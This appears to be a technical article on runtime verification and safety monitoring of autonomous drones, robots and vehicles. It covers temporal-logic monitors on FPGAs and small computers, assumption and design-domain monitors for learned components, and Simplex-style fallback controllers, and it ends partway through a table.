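- At some point in the last 10 steps, the drone was armed and had a satellite fix.
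- At every step so far, the drone was armed and had a satellite fix.

On its own, each rule needs four nodes: two for the propositions, one for "and", and one for the time condition. Only the time conditions differ, so merging the two rules gives a graph with five nodes instead of eight. LoomRV evaluates "armed and had a satellite fix" once per step, however many rules contain it.

The tool also keeps all intermediate results next to each other in two blocks of memory, one for the previous step and one for the current, and swaps the blocks after each step. It reserves enough memory for the worst case at the start, so it never requests more during the run. When checking several properties, the monitor processed 6 to 12 times as much data per second as Reelay, an established tool that builds a separate monitor for each property. Part of this gain comes from the memory layout, because the monitor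 ran 2 to 4.5 times faster even when checking a single property.

Sharing stored results between rules leaves the verdicts unchanged, but it makes the rules depend on each other. If a bit error corrupts the stored result for "armed and had a satellite fix", every rule that uses it may give a wrong verdict. Engineers who want two rules to check each other should not have them share results.

### A circuit for one specification

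Instead of storing formulas as instructions, engineers can turn the specification into a circuit. The stream language RTLola has a compiler for this, which Baumeister and colleagues used for superARTIS, an unmanned research helicopter of the German Aerospace Center. They connected the monitor to the helicopter's data logger, which already collected the position data and had spare capacity, so the monitor added no traffic to the bus.

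They compiled three specifications for a Xilinx ZC702 board. The design software reported these requirements:

| Specification | Lookup tables | Power when idle | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence with 12 sides | 26,181 | 149 mW | 1.871 W |
| Plausibility of each sensor's values | 34,630 | 156 mW | 2.085 W |
| Satellite position compared with accelerometer | 23,261 | 150 mW | 1.911 W |

None of the monitors needed more than 600 bytes of memory. They mainly need logic hardware, because the circuit performs independent calculations in parallel. The geofence monitor checks all 12 sides of the area at the same time, so a more complicated boundary would need a larger circuit. Changing the structure of a rule means compiling and loading a new circuit, which the Robonaut2 team had to avoid.

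For comparison, Baumeister and colleagues give the power use of the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, as 1.1 to 2.7 watts when idle and 2.1 to 6.4 watts at its peak, depending on the model. The FPGA therefore uses much less power when idle, but at its peak it uses about as much as the lowest-power Pi. Schwenger describes a much smaller specification that needed 10,700 lookup tables and 1,735 bits of memory but still had a peak of 1.699 watts. Shortening a specification may therefore reduce chip space more than power use.

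RTLola can average over long periods without storing every reading. One of its examples averages the altitude over two minutes, once a second. At 100 readings a second, the window contains 12,000 values. *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties* (2020) describes how the circuit splits such a window into smaller chunks. With one chunk per second, it stores only 120 sums and 120 counts, and the average is still exact. This works for sums, counts, averages and extremes, but a median would require the individual readings.

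### A programmable circuit inside the processor

Some properties concern the instructions a processor executes, which can number a billion a second. An FPGA is usually too slow to keep up, and the connection between it and the processor cannot carry that much data. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* therefore proposes a fixed circuit on the same chip as the processor. The circuit contains identical units that can each perform any of five simple operations. Engineers program the units and their connections through the chip's pins.

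The largest version handles 16 propositions, 16 operators and time limits of up to 256 steps. It occupies 0.55 square millimetres, about 0.13% of a typical large processor, and runs at 1.25 gigahertz in a 32-nanometre design. In a simulation of a smaller version, loading a new property took 41 clock cycles. The monitor then gave one verdict per cycle, each about 8 to 11 cycles after the event it referred to. These figures come from design software and simulation because nobody has built the chip yet.

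The higher the sampling rate, the less time 256 steps cover. At up to 85 samples a second, they cover the climb rule's three seconds. At the circuit's full speed, they cover about 0.2 microseconds, which is long enough to check that a program performs two instructions in the right order, but a drone barely moves in that time. To monitor flight behaviour, engineers would have to slow the input down, and they would then no longer need the speed that justifies a custom circuit.

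### Sixty formulas on a Raspberry Pi

Where weight and power are less scarce, ordinary software on a small computer may be enough. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, tested their monitor in an autonomous vehicle on public roads. It ran in the boot on a Raspberry Pi 4, which costs about $55 and used less than 4 watts. The vehicle drove 87 kilometres in 120 minutes while the monitor checked 60 formulas 85 times a second.

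At that rate, the monitor has 11.76 milliseconds to evaluate all 60 formulas before the next data arrive. It took 9.57 milliseconds on average and 11.09 at most, so it met the deadline in all 612,000 cycles. Memory use stayed at 12.3 megabytes. SENTIL reported 23 violations during the drive, including three in dense merging traffic where the estimated probability of avoiding a collision fell too low.

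This is the most realistic of the tests described here, and it shows that a cheap computer can check a substantial specification on the road. But the slowest cycle finished only 0.67 milliseconds before the deadline. A formula took about 0.16 milliseconds on average, so four more average formulas would have used up nearly all of that margin. The monitor could not have kept up with twice the sampling rate.

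SENTIL calculates margins in signal temporal logic, so for every "always" it needs the smallest value in a moving window of time. Searching the whole window at each sample would be slow. Instead, the program keeps only values that could still become the smallest. Suppose the margins arrive in this order:

| New margin | Values kept | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 5 | It is the only value |
| 3 m | 3 | The 5 is larger and will leave the window sooner |
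| 4 m | 3, 4 | The 4 will be the smallest once the 3 has left |
| 2 m | 2 | Both older values are larger and will leave sooner |

The first value in the list is always the current minimum. The program adds each value once and deletes it at most once, so the average work per sample stays the same however long the window is. The list still needs enough memory for a whole window, because when the margin rises steadily, the program keeps every value until it leaves the window.

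Some of the vehicle's formulas contained probabilities, such as "the chance of keeping a safe distance for the next 10 seconds must be at least 99%". For these, SENTIL uses a model of the sensor's errors to generate N versions of what the true values could be, evaluates the formula on each, and counts how many satisfy it. To be within ε of the true probability, with at most a chance δ of being wrong, it needs:

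N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Keeping the error within one percentage point, with a 5% chance of being wrong, requires an N of 18,445. Allowing two percentage points reduces N to 4,612. For a threshold of 99%, though, even a one-point error is coarse. More precision makes the check slower on a small computer, so engineers have to decide how much the rule needs. The result also depends on the error model, which comes from calibration data and may not suit a sensor covered in dust.

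The monitors described so far had to cope with very different workloads, so their figures don't amount to a ranking:

| Monitor | Hardware | Workload | Resources | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2U2 | FPGA in Robonaut2's knee | 12 formulas for one kind of fault | 27 of 32 memory blocks and 79.81% of the logic, including the joint controller | Robot hardware on the ground with recorded faults |
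| RTLola | Xilinx ZC702 FPGA board | Three specifications for a helicopter | At most 600 bytes and 2.1 W for each | Figures from the design software |
| Reprogrammable circuit | 32-nanometre chip design | Up to 16 propositions and 256 steps | 0.55 mm² at 1.25 GHz | Design software and simulation |
| SENTIL | Raspberry Pi 4 | 60 formulas, 85 times a second | 12.3 MB, under 4 W, at most 11.09 ms per cycle | 120-minute drive |

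### Deciding which sensors to read

The bottleneck is sometimes the connection that carries data to the monitor, as Rozier and Schumann report of the serial connection in R2U2's earlier applications. Engineers can send less data by reading every sensor less often, but the monitor will then detect violations later.

In *Active Monitoring with RTLola*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Scheerer (2025) use the monitor's current results to determine which sensors to read next. This suits connections that deliver a value only on request, such as the diagnostic port in a car. Engineers add priorities to the specification. In an example with a drone, the geofence check has high priority within 12 units of the boundary and low priority elsewhere, while the altitude check always has medium priority. A scheduler fills the available bandwidth with the highest-priority readings. It treats latitude and longitude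 as one task because the geofence check needs both from the same moment.

Priorities alone could leave a sensor unread forever if more important sensors used up all the bandwidth. The scheduler therefore also accepts deadlines and puts overdue readings ahead of everything else.

The researchers tested the scheduled monitor on 10 flights in a drone simulator. The drone's task was to collect data from two barometers while staying within limits on position and altitude. For comparison, other monitors read all four sensors on the same flights, each at a fixed rate. The scheduled monitor used four values a second, as many as a monitor that read each sensor once a second. It detected violations as early as a monitor that read each sensor twice a second and so used twice the bandwidth. Most of the readings still came from the barometers. The researchers have not yet measured how long the requests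 for readings take on a real drone.

A schedule relies on assumptions about where danger will come from, so it needs the same scrutiny as the rules. In the simulated flights, the deadline ensured a geofence check at least every three seconds. Suppose high priority starts 12 metres from the boundary and the drone flies straight towards it at 5 metres per second. A check at 13 metres still counts as low priority. If the next check comes three seconds later, the drone has flown 15 metres and is 2 metres outside. With the braking distance of 5 metres calculated earlier for this speed, high priority would have to start at least 20 metres from the boundary. A tailwind that made the drone approach faster would increase that distance, and a schedule based on calm weather would then check the position too rarely.

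### What each saving gives up

Engineers whose monitor does not fit have several options. The figures in this table come from the drone's climb rule and the tests above:

| Saving | Example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter deadline | 2 seconds instead of 3, at 1,000 samples a second: 2,001 slots instead of 3,001 | Tolerance for slow but harmless behaviour, such as a climb with a heavy parcel |
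| Lower sampling rate | 10 samples a second instead of 1,000: 31 slots instead of 3,001 | Events that begin and end between two samples |
| Sharing repeated parts | 100 instructions instead of 154 on Robonaut2 | Independence between rules |
| Fixed circuit | At most 600 bytes for each helicopter specification | The ability to change a rule without a new circuit |
| Reading sensors by priority | Half the bandwidth for equally early detection in simulation | Regular data from sensors that the schedule considers unimportant |
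| Checking from a log instead | No on-board computing for that rule | Any response during the flight |

Lowering the sampling rate saves the most memory here, and it does very little harm to the climb rule because a drone's altitude hardly changes in a thousandth of a second. A fast rate would even make the rule worse. *Rising* requires two increases in a row, and at 1,000 samples a second random noise in the altimeter would soon produce them, so a drone that never climbed could satisfy the rule. The monitor should check the motor rule whenever a motor command arrives, however, because a command that stops the motors for a twentieth of a second could fall between two samples taken a tenth of a second apart.

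Shortening a rule's deadline to save memory also changes what the rule requires. Engineers should choose the deadline based on the hazard, then provide enough memory to monitor it. If they shorten it to fit the chip, the monitor may flag harmless flights, and operators may learn to ignore its alarms.

If some rules have to move to the log, engineers can use the priorities from the hazard analysis to choose which ones. First, though, they can look for work that the monitor does only for their convenience. NASA's Lunar Gateway project, which is developing a space station to orbit the Moon, chose R2U2 partly because its resource use has a guaranteed limit. In *Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification*, Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier describe how they added readable names for formulas without using up the resources available within that limit. During development, the monitor prints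 the names next to its verdicts. The spacecraft version uses the same specification but leaves out the printing code, and the names stay in a separate file.

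## Detecting that the system has left its design conditions

The ground crew's rooftop scan at Tolleson went out of date when the operator raised the crane. The climb, area and motor rules could not have revealed this because none of them concerned the crane.

Proofs and test results can stop applying when conditions change. Suppose a proof that a car always stops in time assumes a dry road. In rain, the car may drive for hours without breaking a rule because nobody steps in front of it, but the proof no longer shows that it would stop in time. A policy can also take a system outside its design conditions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can move through a crowded hospital corridor but is barred from it by hospital policy at certain hours. The paper argues that every guarantee that depends on the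 certified domain is void outside it, whatever the robot can physically do.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) criticises the usual separation of development-time from runtime assurance because the resulting safety argument cannot adapt when conditions change. An assumption monitor connects the two by checking at runtime whether the conditions assumed in design still hold. An alarm means that the evidence from development no longer applies, even if the system has behaved correctly so far.

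### Testing the premises of a proof

Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, built such a monitor for a simulated service robot that makes deliveries. The robot had to satisfy "passive safety", which means that no collision may happen while the robot itself is moving. It starts to brake when an oncoming obstacle is closer than

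d = v · t + v_max · t + b

Here v is the robot's speed, t its braking time, v_max the highest speed it assumes for obstacles, and b a small buffer. The researchers used a model checker to prove that the robot never causes a collision, provided no obstacle moves faster than v_max. In their tests, v_max was always 0.2 metres per second.

The robot's braking formula assumes that obstacles move no faster than 0.2 m/s, which is very slow. Suppose the robot drives at 0.5 m/s, needs 2 seconds to brake and has a buffer of 0.1 metres, so that it starts to brake when an obstacle is 1.5 metres away. For a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s, the formula would require 3.9 metres. A monitor for the rule "never collide" would report nothing until the impact. The assumption monitor measures the speed of obstacles within a set radius. If one exceeds 0.2 m/s, the robot starts to brake, even if that obstacle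 is still more than 1.5 metres away.

The radius has to be large enough for the robot to stop in time. The researchers varied both the radius and the obstacle's top speed. The robot collided even with obstacles that kept to the assumed speed when the radius was small, and it still hit some that far exceeded that speed when the radius was large. Between these extremes, the monitor prevented collisions at a range of obstacle speeds above 0.2 m/s, which the proof did not cover. The simulation had only one lane and one moving obstacle. The researchers also translated the verified model into program code by hand, so a translation error could also have invalidated the proof.

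Assumptions also make proofs easier, which gives engineers a reason to add more of them. In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) studied a cruise control program with four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. They then assumed that drivers never press both pedals at once and accelerate only when it is safe, which rules out six of the 16 possible combinations.

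The researchers wanted to prove that after conditions have been safe, the car will always eventually find them safe again or brake. The two assumptions cut the model checker's search from 4,906 states to 1,677, and its running time from about half an hour to just over eight minutes. They wrote the assumptions once, in a formal notation for sequences of events, and generated both the model for the proof and the runtime monitor from that text. This means an engineer cannot update the assumptions in one and forget the other. However, the researchers had not yet proved that the generated model expresses exactly what the notation specifies.

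They also tested a version of the program that lets the driver override it. This version is safe only if the assumptions hold, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from braking. In the simulator, this could cause a crash. The monitor logged an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, marking the car's state as unverified.

Such an alarm doesn't always mean danger. Ferrando and colleagues point out that pressing both pedals violates an assumption but might do no harm. They leave open how a monitor could separate critical violations from acceptable ones. The distinction matters less during testing, because developers can respond to any violation by weakening the assumption and repeating the proof. Once the car is on the road, somebody has to have decided in advance which alarms justify taking control from the driver.

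### Deriving the check from the proof

Engineers who list assumptions by hand may overlook one, as the Robonaut2 team did when it assumed the encoder would hold its value. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead derives the list from the verified model. The method applies to models that combine a controller's decisions with equations for the physics.

Mitsch and Platzer's running example is a water tank that must never overflow. The tank holds at most m litres and currently contains x. The controller chooses a flow f in litres per second, negative for draining, and chooses again after at most ε seconds. The model allows any flow from −1 up to (m − x)/ε, the rate that would fill the tank in exactly ε seconds. They prove that every controller within these limits keeps the level between 0 and m.

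At run time, the monitor reads the previous level x, the new level x⁺, the chosen flow f and the elapsed time t. It then checks whether the model could have produced this step:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε  ∧  x⁺ = x + f · t  ∧  x ≥ 0  ∧  x⁺ ≥ 0  ∧  0 ≤ t ≤ ε

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, already contains 9, and the controller must decide at least every 2 seconds. The highest permitted flow is then (10 − 9)/2 = 0.5 litres per second. Four possible steps, with made-up measurements, look like this:

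| Situation | Flow (l/s) | Time (s) | New level (l) | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything fits | 0.4 | 2.0 | 9.80 | Satisfied |
| Controller chooses too much flow | 0.8 | 1.0 | 9.80 | Violated: 0.8 is more than 0.5 |
| Inlet valve leaks | 0.4 | 2.0 | 9.90 | Violated: the model predicts 9.80 |
| Controller decides too late | 0.4 | 2.4 | 9.96 | Violated: 2.4 is more than 2.0 |

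The tank does not overflow in any of these cases, so a monitor for the safety property alone would report no problem. Mitsch and Platzer reject such a monitor because it reacts only after the water is over the edge. The derived condition detects the leaking valve, where the controller works correctly but the physics no longer matches the equation on which the proof relies. An unexpected tailwind would cause the same kind of mismatch for a drone, bringing it closer to the boundary than its commanded speed and the elapsed time could explain.

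For the tank, an engineer could have written this condition by reading the model carefully. Even there, the clock t is reset to 0 but then grows until the next decision, so an engineer could wrongly require t to be 0. ModelPlex uses a theorem prover to avoid such mistakes. It starts from a formula that is true exactly when at least one run of the model leads from the old measurements to the new ones. This formula contains loops and differential equations, which a monitor could hardly evaluate in time. Before the system goes into service, the prover therefore replaces the formula with an arithmetic condition that implies it, so the monitor only has to insert numbers.

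The method produces monitors for three moments in the control cycle. A controller monitor checks the chosen flow before the valves move. A model monitor performs the full check described above after the new level reading arrives. This can be too late, because a large enough leak could make the tank overflow within a single step. A prediction monitor therefore checks whether the tank could overflow before the next decision, assuming that reality deviates from the model by no more than a stated amount.

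Suppose leaks can add at most 0.1 litres per second. The highest level after 2 seconds is then 9 + 2(f + 0.1), which stays within 10 only if f is at most 0.4. A flow of 0.45 would pass the controller monitor but fail the prediction monitor. If the flow passes the prediction monitor and the leak stays within the bound, the tank is still safe when the model monitor reports the mismatch, leaving time to switch to a verified fallback.

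The guarantee depends on that bound. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if the real system may be arbitrarily far from the model. They also recommend some slack when comparing levels, because water in a real tank never follows the equation exactly. With 0.2 litres of slack, though, the monitor would have missed the leak in the table. The comparison should also allow for measurement error, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state the sensors can only partly measure.

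ModelPlex also compares only the variables in the model. If a model of a delivery flight included position, speed and boundary but no obstacles, its monitor would report no violation until the drone hit a crane.

### Monitoring the operational design domain

Engineers often have no model of a machine-learning system that they can prove properties of, but they can still write down its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in. For road vehicles, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) lists restrictions on surroundings, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adopted the term for machine learning in aircraft.

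Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested an ODD monitor in flight at DLR. The scenario was an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing pad. A small unmanned aircraft played the part of the taxi, and puppets stood in for the people. A neural network searched the images from a downward-facing camera for people, while the monitor checked whether the network was working under suitable conditions. These were narrower than the conditions for the aircraft:

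| Quantity | Limits for the aircraft | Limits for the person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

Each limit excludes images in which people are harder to detect. A person covers fewer pixels from higher up, speed blurs the picture, and a tilted camera shows people from an angle the network has rarely seen. The researchers also restricted the flights to a small part of an airfield with a uniform background, because trees, cars and houses would have made detection harder.

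An aircraft flying at 70 metres and 12 m/s is therefore within its own limits but outside the domain of its person detector. A "no people found" result from that height would be little evidence that the area is clear. The lower limit matters even more, because every landing ends below 20 metres. The detector can check the pad for people earlier in the descent, but it is outside its domain for the last 20 metres, when a person who walks onto the pad would be in most danger. Either another safeguard has to cover those 20 metres, or the engineers have to collect images from lower altitudes and extend the detector's domain.

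Checking a range is simple, and Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, note that engineers can verify and certify rule-based monitors of this kind. Choosing the limits is harder. EASA's definition also includes dependencies between them. For instance, a speed that blurs the image at 20 metres may be harmless at 50, because each pixel covers more ground. Torens and colleagues set their limits using their training data and engineering judgement. Such limits mark the extent of the available evidence, and the detector may begin to fail at different values.

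Simulation can help find that second line. Torfah and colleagues learn a monitor for the domain from simulated runs. For the person detector, engineers could simulate thousands of approaches at different altitudes, speeds and light levels, mark those in which the detector misses somebody, and fit a simple rule to the quantities an aircraft can measure. The rule might permit 60 metres at noon but only 35 at dusk. The engineers would then search the simulator for approaches that the rule misjudges and use them to improve it. How well the rule works depends on how realistic the simulator is. If simulated people never carry umbrellas, the rule will not reflect how umbrellas affect detection.

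Some conditions are hard to measure. Dario and colleagues define a domain for a network that finds the runway in a picture taken during landing. The domain requires clear daylight, no fog or rain, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and a position and orientation within a specified approach cone. Their monitor checks only the cone, because their dataset doesn't record weather or lighting. It would therefore accept a picture taken in thick fog if the aircraft was within the cone.

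Separate limits on speed, light and weather do not describe a situation, such as a cyclist overtaking a bus that is pulling out. DLR's *Scenario-based Monitoring* reports work on monitors for whole scenarios, including a project that uses them to detect novel driving situations at run time.

### Comparing inputs with the training data

Where nobody can write down the relevant condition, a monitor can compare each new input with the data from which the network learned. Inputs that differ too much are "out of distribution". A simple version, which Torens and colleagues and Dario and colleagues both use, reduces each image to four numbers: brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of disorder) and the amount of edges. In Dario and colleagues' version:

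1. Before the flight, a program calculates the four numbers for every training image and fits a curve to each set of values.
2. The engineers choose a cut-off, such as the most extreme 1%.
3. During the flight, the monitor calculates the same numbers for each new image and flags it if any of them lies beyond the cut-off.

This catches the fog that the cone check misses, if the fog makes the picture unusually bright or removes enough edges. It also causes false alarms by design. If each of the four checks rejects 1% of ordinary images, together they can reject up to 4%. The method doesn't identify what is in the picture. The monitor would probably accept an image of the crane at Tolleson, because a crane boom in clear daylight hardly changes the picture's overall brightness or disorder. Dario and colleagues distinguish between shifts in the form of the data, such as weather or sensor noise,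 and shifts in its meaning, such as a new type of object. Detecting a shift in meaning requires a method that can interpret the image, usually another learned model.

Training data often doesn't match the ODD. When Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic training images against the approach cone, only 7,868, about 64%, lay inside it. A network trained on the full set would have learned from thousands of views outside its ODD. The researchers removed those images before training.

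The test used 2,212 further images of 79 runways absent from the network's training data. It also used 15 altered versions of this set, made by adding blur, noise, fog, frosted-glass blur or changes in brightness, each at three strengths. The alterations did not change the aircraft's recorded position, so the cone check could not detect them.

Their third monitor examines the network's internal values. During training, a program records the values in the last layer whenever the network finds a runway correctly, groups similar records and draws a box around each group. In flight, the monitor treats a result as suspect if its values fall outside every box. Such a monitor looks for signs that the network is about to make a mistake, whether or not the image is unusual. Because it needs access to the internal values, it does not suit a detector that a supplier delivers as a closed unit.

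### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

Dario and colleagues stress that a network may handle unfamiliar images well and fail on familiar ones. The consequences are easy to underestimate. Suppose an aircraft's camera supplies 10,000 images, of which 500 are unfamiliar. The network makes a mistake on 20% of the unfamiliar images and on 1% of the familiar ones. Even a perfect novelty monitor, which flags exactly the 500 unfamiliar images, would give this result:

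| | Network wrong | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, so the monitor rejects it | 100 | 400 |
| Familiar, so the monitor accepts it | 95 | 9,405 |

The monitor stops only about half of the 195 mistakes, and four out of five of its alarms are for images the network interpreted correctly. Here the network is 20 times as likely to misinterpret an unfamiliar image as a familiar one, but familiar images are so much more common that they cause nearly as many errors.

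Developers should therefore judge such a monitor by the mistakes it stops rather than by how well it recognises novelty. Dario and colleagues use three measures. *Safety gain* is the share of dangerous cases the monitor rejects, *residual hazard* is the share of dangerous cases it lets through, and *availability cost* is the share of harmless cases it rejects. For a landing aircraft, a high availability cost means many aborted landings, which carry their own risks.

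Mistakes on familiar inputs can have many causes. One is an adversarial attack, in which somebody alters an image too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the network misread it. Performance can also decline without an attacker, and *DIN SPEC 91527* (Weimer, Meyer-Vitali et al., 2025) sets out goals, methods and metrics for monitoring that kind of decline.

A person can help when an input is new but not necessarily dangerous. In *ILeSiA* (2024), a robot arm works on a board of switches and doors while a learned estimator gives each camera image a risk score. The robot stops if the score is high, for instance when a door has failed to open and the next step is to reach behind it. The robot also pauses if the image is unlike anything in the estimator's training data, and prompts its supervisor to label the situation as safe or risky. That label is used to update the estimator. Pausing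 for an answer makes sense for a stationary arm, but a drone in flight can rarely wait for one.

### Detecting that a task is failing

A learned monitor can also watch the task instead of the input and estimate whether the task is going wrong. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) presents one for robot arms. The monitor uses the written instruction and the last eight sets of camera images to estimate which phase the task is in, such as picking up or handing over, whether something has failed and whether the task is complete. It uses no data from the robot's controller, so engineers can add it to robots whose control software they can't inspect.

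Recordings of robots at work are plentiful, but few show failures, and somebody has to label those that do. The monitor was therefore trained in two stages. It first learned from 25 hours of unlabelled recordings of 12 tasks, mainly by predicting what the cameras would show next, given the robot's commands. It then learned from a small number of labelled runs of four tasks. The test set contained 66 other runs of the same four tasks, including unsuccessful attempts and deliberate errors by human operators.

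With 52 labelled runs, the monitor identified the phase correctly 93% of the time, but it was much worse at recognising failures. The researchers measured this with average precision, which summarises how many alarms are genuine as the monitor is made more sensitive; a perfect monitor scores 100%:

| Monitor | Failure detection, 52 labelled runs | Failure detection, 100 labelled runs |
|---|---|---|
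| RoboMonitor | 45.9% | 72.0% |
| Robometer, adapted to the same task | 59.4% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, adapted to the same task | 46.4% | 61.0% |

Gemini Robotics ER 2, a general model that received a few labelled examples but no further training, reached 32.5%. All three adapted monitors improved considerably with more labelled runs. RoboMonitor learned what normal progress looks like from many hours of mostly successful work, but it still needed examples to recognise failure. This suggests that it may be poor at detecting kinds of failure that nobody has recorded.

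Ajith and colleagues then connected the monitor to software that responds to a failure with a prepared recovery, such as another attempt at a grasp. They ran 40 trials with two real robot arms that packed reels into a box, and 40 in simulation with arms that sorted tools:

| | Packing reels, real robot | Sorting tools, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 15 of 18 | 11 of 12 |
| Successful recoveries | 13 of 15 | 11 of 11 |
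| False recovery triggers | 0 | 0 |
| Trials completed | 35 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

These are good results for a monitor that uses only cameras, and it needed at most 0.2 seconds per estimate. However, there were few trials. If they are representative, 15 detections out of 18 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 59% to 96%. No false triggers in 80 trials is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4 per 100, which would be a nuisance in a factory that packs a thousand reels a day.

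The trials also used tasks for which the monitor had labelled examples. Tool sorting was missing from the 25 hours of unlabelled recordings used in the first stage of training, so the monitor had worked on a task that was new to that stage, but it had not been tested on an entirely new one. A learned monitor also has design conditions, and its estimates may become unreliable in the same unfamiliar situations where the robot most needs checking.

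### Checking a learned detector against lidar

A second sensor that works on a different principle offers a way around some of these problems. DLR has tried this in a flight test that cross-checked a learned object detector against lidar. Such a comparison doesn't require the monitor to judge whether an image is familiar. For the landing pad, the rule could be:

G (camera_clear → lidar_clear)

The monitor checks that whenever the network finds no people in the image, the lidar also finds nothing on the pad taller than, say, 50 centimetres. If a woman with an umbrella stands on the pad and the network fails to recognise her, the lidar still registers an object, and the monitor reports the disagreement. The height check can't distinguish a person from a suitcase, but an air taxi shouldn't land on either. Unlike the network, the check needs no training on people.

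Dario and colleagues caution that redundant observation is difficult for complex visual tasks, because there is often no straightforward alternative to a neural network. For example, lidar can measure whether something is standing on a pad, but it is much less useful for judging whether a person at the edge is about to step onto it.

Comparing the camera with the lidar also has limits that a monitor should check. If the lidar's beams are half a degree apart, they reach the ground about 26 centimetres apart from an altitude of 30 metres, and several would hit a standing adult. From 100 metres the gap is about 87 centimetres, so a person could stand between the beams, and both sensors could wrongly show the pad as clear.

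## Responding to a violation in time

If an air taxi's camera and lidar disagree about the landing pad, the taxi should not land there. It then needs enough height and battery charge to do something else. A monitor's verdict therefore helps only if it comes while a safe response is still possible and somebody has prepared that response.

### A simple fallback behind a complex function

Engineers often use the Simplex architecture, in which a capable but untrusted controller flies the drone in normal conditions and a decision module switches to a simpler, verified controller when danger is near. Such designs are more broadly called run-time assurance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name Simplex to a 1998 paper and the best-known summary of the idea, using "simplicity to control complexity", to 2001.

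The aviation version is a standard, F3269-21, from the standards body ASTM International. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which engineers show before release that a function is reliable enough. It is meant for functions whose developers did not follow the usual aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf products. The parts have their own names:

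| Part | What it does | Example in a delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the job, but without enough evidence that it is reliable | Learned route planner |
| Input manager | Checks data before the trusted parts use them | Comparison of two satellite receivers |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects a fallback | Geofence monitor |
| Switch | Passes on commands from the selected source | Link between planner, fallback and motors |
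| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Braking and hovering |

The trusted parts must meet the level of assurance required for the complex function's task. If a wrong route could kill somebody, the monitor, the switch and the fallback all need the strictest development process, but the planner does not. The standard is partly meant to let developers update the planner later without repeating much of the certification.

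Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped draft the standard, also say engineers must check that a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe in every condition in which the complex function may operate. If either is missing, they must develop it or forbid operation in that condition. For example, a fallback that lands the drone on the spot does not cover flights over a lake.

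### The last moment to hand over

A drone that flies at 20 m/s towards a boundary 10 metres away has not yet broken the area rule, but no fallback can stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the fallback can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. The monitor must hand over while every state the drone could reach before the fallback takes effect is still recoverable:

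Reach(s, ∗, τ) ⊆ R

Here s is the current state, τ is the time until the fallback takes effect, and R is the set of recoverable states. The asterisk means the untrusted controller may give any command during τ. The monitor switches to the fallback as soon as the condition fails.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, shows how to choose τ. Its monitor checks the condition every Δ seconds and looks 2Δ ahead, because one period may pass before the next check and another before the fallback runs. The method requires knowing the full range of commands the untrusted controller can give, but not proving anything about how that controller works.

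Suppose a drone's monitor runs every 0.3 seconds, so that up to 0.6 seconds pass between a sample and the handover. The drone flies at v = 20 m/s, and the fallback brakes at a = 4 m/s². The alarm must then sound at this distance from the boundary or earlier:

v · τ + v² / 2a = 20 · 0.6 + 20² / (2 · 4) = 12 + 50 = 62 metres

This calculation assumes that the drone keeps a constant speed until the handover, and that its sensors are exact. Other assumptions require more room:

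| Change | Travel before braking (m) | Braking distance (m) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 50.0 | 62.0 |
| Measured position is wrong by 3 m | 12.0 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Measured speed is 1 m/s too low | 12.6 | 55.1 | 67.7 |
| Controller accelerates at 4 m/s² until the handover | 12.7 | 62.7 | 75.4 |
| Tailwind adds 5 m/s to the speed over the ground | 15.0 | 78.1 | 93.1 |

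A position error adds only its own size to the distance the drone needs, but extra speed has a larger effect because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. With the position error, the acceleration and the tailwind combined, the drone needs 113 metres. A faulty controller may well accelerate the drone, so 62 metres is enough only if the drone cannot fly faster than 20 m/s.

### When the handover takes longer than planned

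How far a calculation like this can be from reality is clear from a test by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of its planned path along a pavement. They repeatedly reversed its steering commands to see whether the fallback would take over in time. In a simulation that used the same equations as their safety analysis, looking ahead by one control step, or 0.05 seconds, was enough in all 4,000 runs. The real robot, driving in circles of different sizes, needed much more:

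| Look-ahead (s) | Takeovers | Safety violations | Largest deviation from the path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 27 | 11.44 |
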